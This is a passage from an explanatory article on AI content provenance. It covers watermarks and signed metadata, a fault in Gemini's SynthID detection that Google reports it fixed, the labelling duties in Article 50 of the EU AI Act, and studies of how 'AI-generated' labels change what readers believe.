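| Valid signed metadata that records AI use | The signer's software recorded AI use, and the file has not changed since | How much AI changed, and whether the record is right |
| Valid signed metadata from a camera | The camera signed this file | Whether someone staged the scene or photographed a screen |
| AI watermark found | A tool that adds this watermark very probably generated or edited the content | How much AI changed, and whether the picture misleads |
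| No metadata and no watermark | Almost nothing | Whether AI was involved |

Someone could even use a genuine watermark to discredit a real photograph, by running the photograph through an AI editor that changes one corner, posting the copy, and inviting people to test it. Because the watermark would be real, this trick would be harder to expose than the forged ChatGPT error message. The best response would be to find the untouched original, as fact-checkers did with Netanyahu's press conference.

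### Gemini's contradictory answers

Software that reads watermarks can fail even when the watermark is intact. In *Warning*, Schenk, co-founder of the fact-checking site Lead Stories, describes how Google's chatbot Gemini first told him that a video had a SynthID watermark and, in later chats, that the same file had none.

To find the cause, Schenk had Gemini create a picture of a robot and animate it, and he took a photograph and a short video of himself. He uploaded each of the four files to a separate chat and asked whether it had a SynthID watermark. He then uploaded its real or AI-made counterpart to the same chat and asked again. Each time, Gemini gave the same answer for the second file as for the first, so it called both authentic files watermarked and found no watermark in either AI-made one. His colleagues got the same result with other files, even when the first was a picture and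 the second a video.

Google told Lead Stories on 16 July 2026 that it had fixed the fault, and Schenk found the same in his own tests. He suspects the problem came from building the detector into a chatbot. After every question, Gemini displayed a notice that it was contacting a verification tool, so the detector may have worked properly while the chatbot repeated its earlier answer. In that case, a laboratory test of the watermark would not have revealed the fault. Anyone who tested several files in one chat before the fix should retest them.

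OpenAI now uses SynthID as well, but Gemini still recognises only Google's own marks, so people have to check ChatGPT pictures on OpenAI's separate website. Gemini can therefore return "no watermark" for a picture that has OpenAI's watermark. IPTC, a standards body for news and photo metadata, notes that fact-checkers have to upload a picture to each company's system in turn (IPTC, 2026).

### What Article 50 requires

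The marking and labelling duties in Article 50 of the EU's AI Act have applied since 2 August 2026. An amendment that took effect on 27 July, described in White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), gave the developers of generative systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output, but it did not delay the visible labels. The table summarises the duties that concern AI content, as set out in the European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026).

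| Who | Duty | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that offer generative AI ("providers") | Mark the output in a machine-readable way and make a means of detection available | Standard editing, and changes that don't substantially alter the material |
| Organisations and professionals who use it ("deployers") | Visibly label deepfakes | Lighter disclosure for obvious art, satire and fiction |
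| The same users | Label AI text that informs the public on matters of public interest | Text that a person has reviewed and for which someone takes editorial responsibility |
| Platforms that only distribute content | None under Article 50 | |

People who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes do not have to label what they make. The web developer who made the picture of Elizaldy Co "for fun" would presumably be exempt, although Google would still have to mark his file.

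A deepfake under the Act is a picture, recording or video that resembles existing people, objects, places or events and falsely appears authentic. The Commission interprets "existing" broadly enough to cover things that could plausibly exist, but not, for example, a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower. The maker does not have to intend to deceive anyone.

The Commission's distinction between light and substantial editing determines which pictures count as AI content. Its examples of exempt edits include removing dust spots, minor cropping, lightening, and blurring faces. Replacing a face requires a mark, as does paraphrasing a text in a way that changes its style and meaning. Many of the background and lighting edits on which NewsGuard's five detectors disagreed would probably be exempt.

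The European Commission changed which uses of AI require a mark between its draft and final text. Covington, a law firm, summarised the draft as requiring marks on AI translations and on black-and-white pictures converted to colour, but the final version exempts both. A count of "AI content" based on the draft would therefore include an AI-translated article that a count based on the final text would leave out.

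Software can't easily apply the line, because it depends on meaning and an editing program has only the pixels to work from. Removing a person may change nothing important in a holiday photograph but falsify an event in a news photograph. The program's developer can mark every generative edit, which brings back Meta's problem, or let some meaningful edits go unmarked. The exemption allows the developer to skip the mark for a removed speck but doesn't require it.

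A voluntary code of practice, published in June 2026, gives companies a way to show that they comply. Around 190 organisations had signed it by 31 July, according to the law firm Paul Weiss (2026). Signatories must generally mark their output in at least two ways, such as signed metadata and a watermark, because no single technique is good enough. They must also provide a way to detect these marks, normally free of charge. By 2 February 2027 they must make their watermark detectors work together, so that fact-checkers no longer need to try every company's tool.

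The code does not require a watermark on text shorter than 200 tokens, or about 150 words. Nearly all the posts in the Reynolds and Kirkland Lake cases would fall under that limit, so the watermarks will do little to settle disputes about short posts.

### When the attribution is wrong

Article 50 requires companies and users to disclose what they already know about how their content was made, so an honest publisher doesn't need a detector. The rule is harder to apply when an authority has to decide whether someone has failed to disclose AI use.

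If a regulator suspects a website of publishing AI-written political articles without review, and the articles have no watermark, the remaining evidence is style, a detector's score or perhaps a leaked prompt. An author who used no AI can't prove it by pointing to the missing watermark. A breach can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (for small companies, whichever is lower). A detector score that is good enough for estimating how many of thousands of pages are AI-written would be poor evidence for a fine.

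The penalties also encourage companies to label too much. Article 50's duties all concern disclosure, and none forbids labelling a genuine photograph as AI-made, so a cautious company has a reason to label when in doubt. The Act does require a developer's marking and detection tools to be reliable, which includes distinguishing the developer's AI output from other content, so a fault like Gemini's might now count as a breach. But a platform that only distributes pictures has no duties under Article 50, so the article would not cover a repeat of Meta's 2024 mistake.

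The opposite error, an AI fake with no label, is more likely to come from people who ignore the law. Article 50 covers users outside the EU who direct their AI content at Europeans. CopyCop's operators should therefore label any French articles they publish without human review, but they are unlikely to. An operator who reviews every article and openly takes editorial responsibility doesn't need a label, even for propaganda.

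The EU's Digital Services Act covers part of what Article 50 leaves out. It lists prominent marks on deceptively realistic pictures, audio and video, whatever tool made them, among the measures that very large platforms may take against the risks they create. A platform could therefore mark the re-edited Klitschko interview without first establishing whether the hoaxers had used AI.

### How labels change what people believe

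Experiments suggest that readers doubt content labeled as AI-generated even when it is true. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, showed news headlines to 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. An "AI-generated" label made headlines seem less accurate and made people less willing to share them, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a person or AI had written them. The effect was about a third as large as that of labeling a headline false. It arose because people assumed AI had written the whole headline without human supervision, much the same misunderstanding that angered the photographers.

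Labels do help against misleading pictures. In *Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) showed misleading AI images to 7,579 Americans. Every label reduced belief in the accompanying claims, but labels that mentioned only the use of AI did little to reduce people's willingness to engage with the posts. The study used only misleading images, so it didn't measure how much labels reduce belief in true claims. The experiment with the forged fact-check of Frans Timmermans's genuine video did find such a reduction.

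If a label reduces belief about equally in true and false content, its benefit depends on how much of the labelled content is misleading. On a platform where most AI pictures are harmless, it will mostly reduce belief in harmless pictures.

Labels may also affect how credible people find unlabelled content. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) attached fact-checkers' warnings to some false headlines but not others. People who saw these warnings rated the false headlines without warnings as more accurate than did people who saw no warnings. The warnings concerned truth, not AI, so the result supports but doesn't prove the worry that AI labels make unlabelled content seem more credible.

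The worry would be justified on a hypothetical platform with 10,000 pictures, of which 9,000 are photographs, 950 are AI pictures from honest users, and 50 are AI fakes meant to deceive. Labels appear on 60% of the honest AI pictures, but the deceivers remove every mark from theirs.

| | All pictures, before labels | Pictures without a label, afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 10,000 | 9,430 |
| Made with AI | 1,000 (10%) | 430 (4.6%) |
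| Meant to deceive | 50 (0.50%) | 50 (0.53%) |

A picture without a label is now less likely to be AI-generated than before, but very slightly more likely to be deceptive. A viewer who takes the missing label as a sign of honesty is therefore worse off.

Supporters of labelling can reply that many deceivers are careless. DFRLab found OpenAI's visible mark on fake profile pictures in Moldova, and CopyCop's operators published instructions to their own AI model. If labels caught half of the 50 fakes, 0.27% of the unlabelled pictures would be deceptive, about half the original share. Labels would also stop honest jokes and illustrations from misleading people once strangers share them. And a label based on a developer's own mark avoids most of the errors that detectors make. These are good arguments for labels based on developers' marks, provided that the label describes what the mark records,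 as "edited with AI" does, but they are much weaker arguments for labels based on a detector's score.

Pennycook and colleagues removed the unwanted effect in their experiment by attaching "verified" labels to some of the true headlines, so a missing label no longer suggested that someone had checked the story. Cameras that sign their pictures could do something similar for photographs, but the photographers who most need to be believed may not have such a camera. A phone video from Sudan that has passed through several messaging apps would arrive without a signature, and viewers who had learned to expect one might trust it less than they do now.
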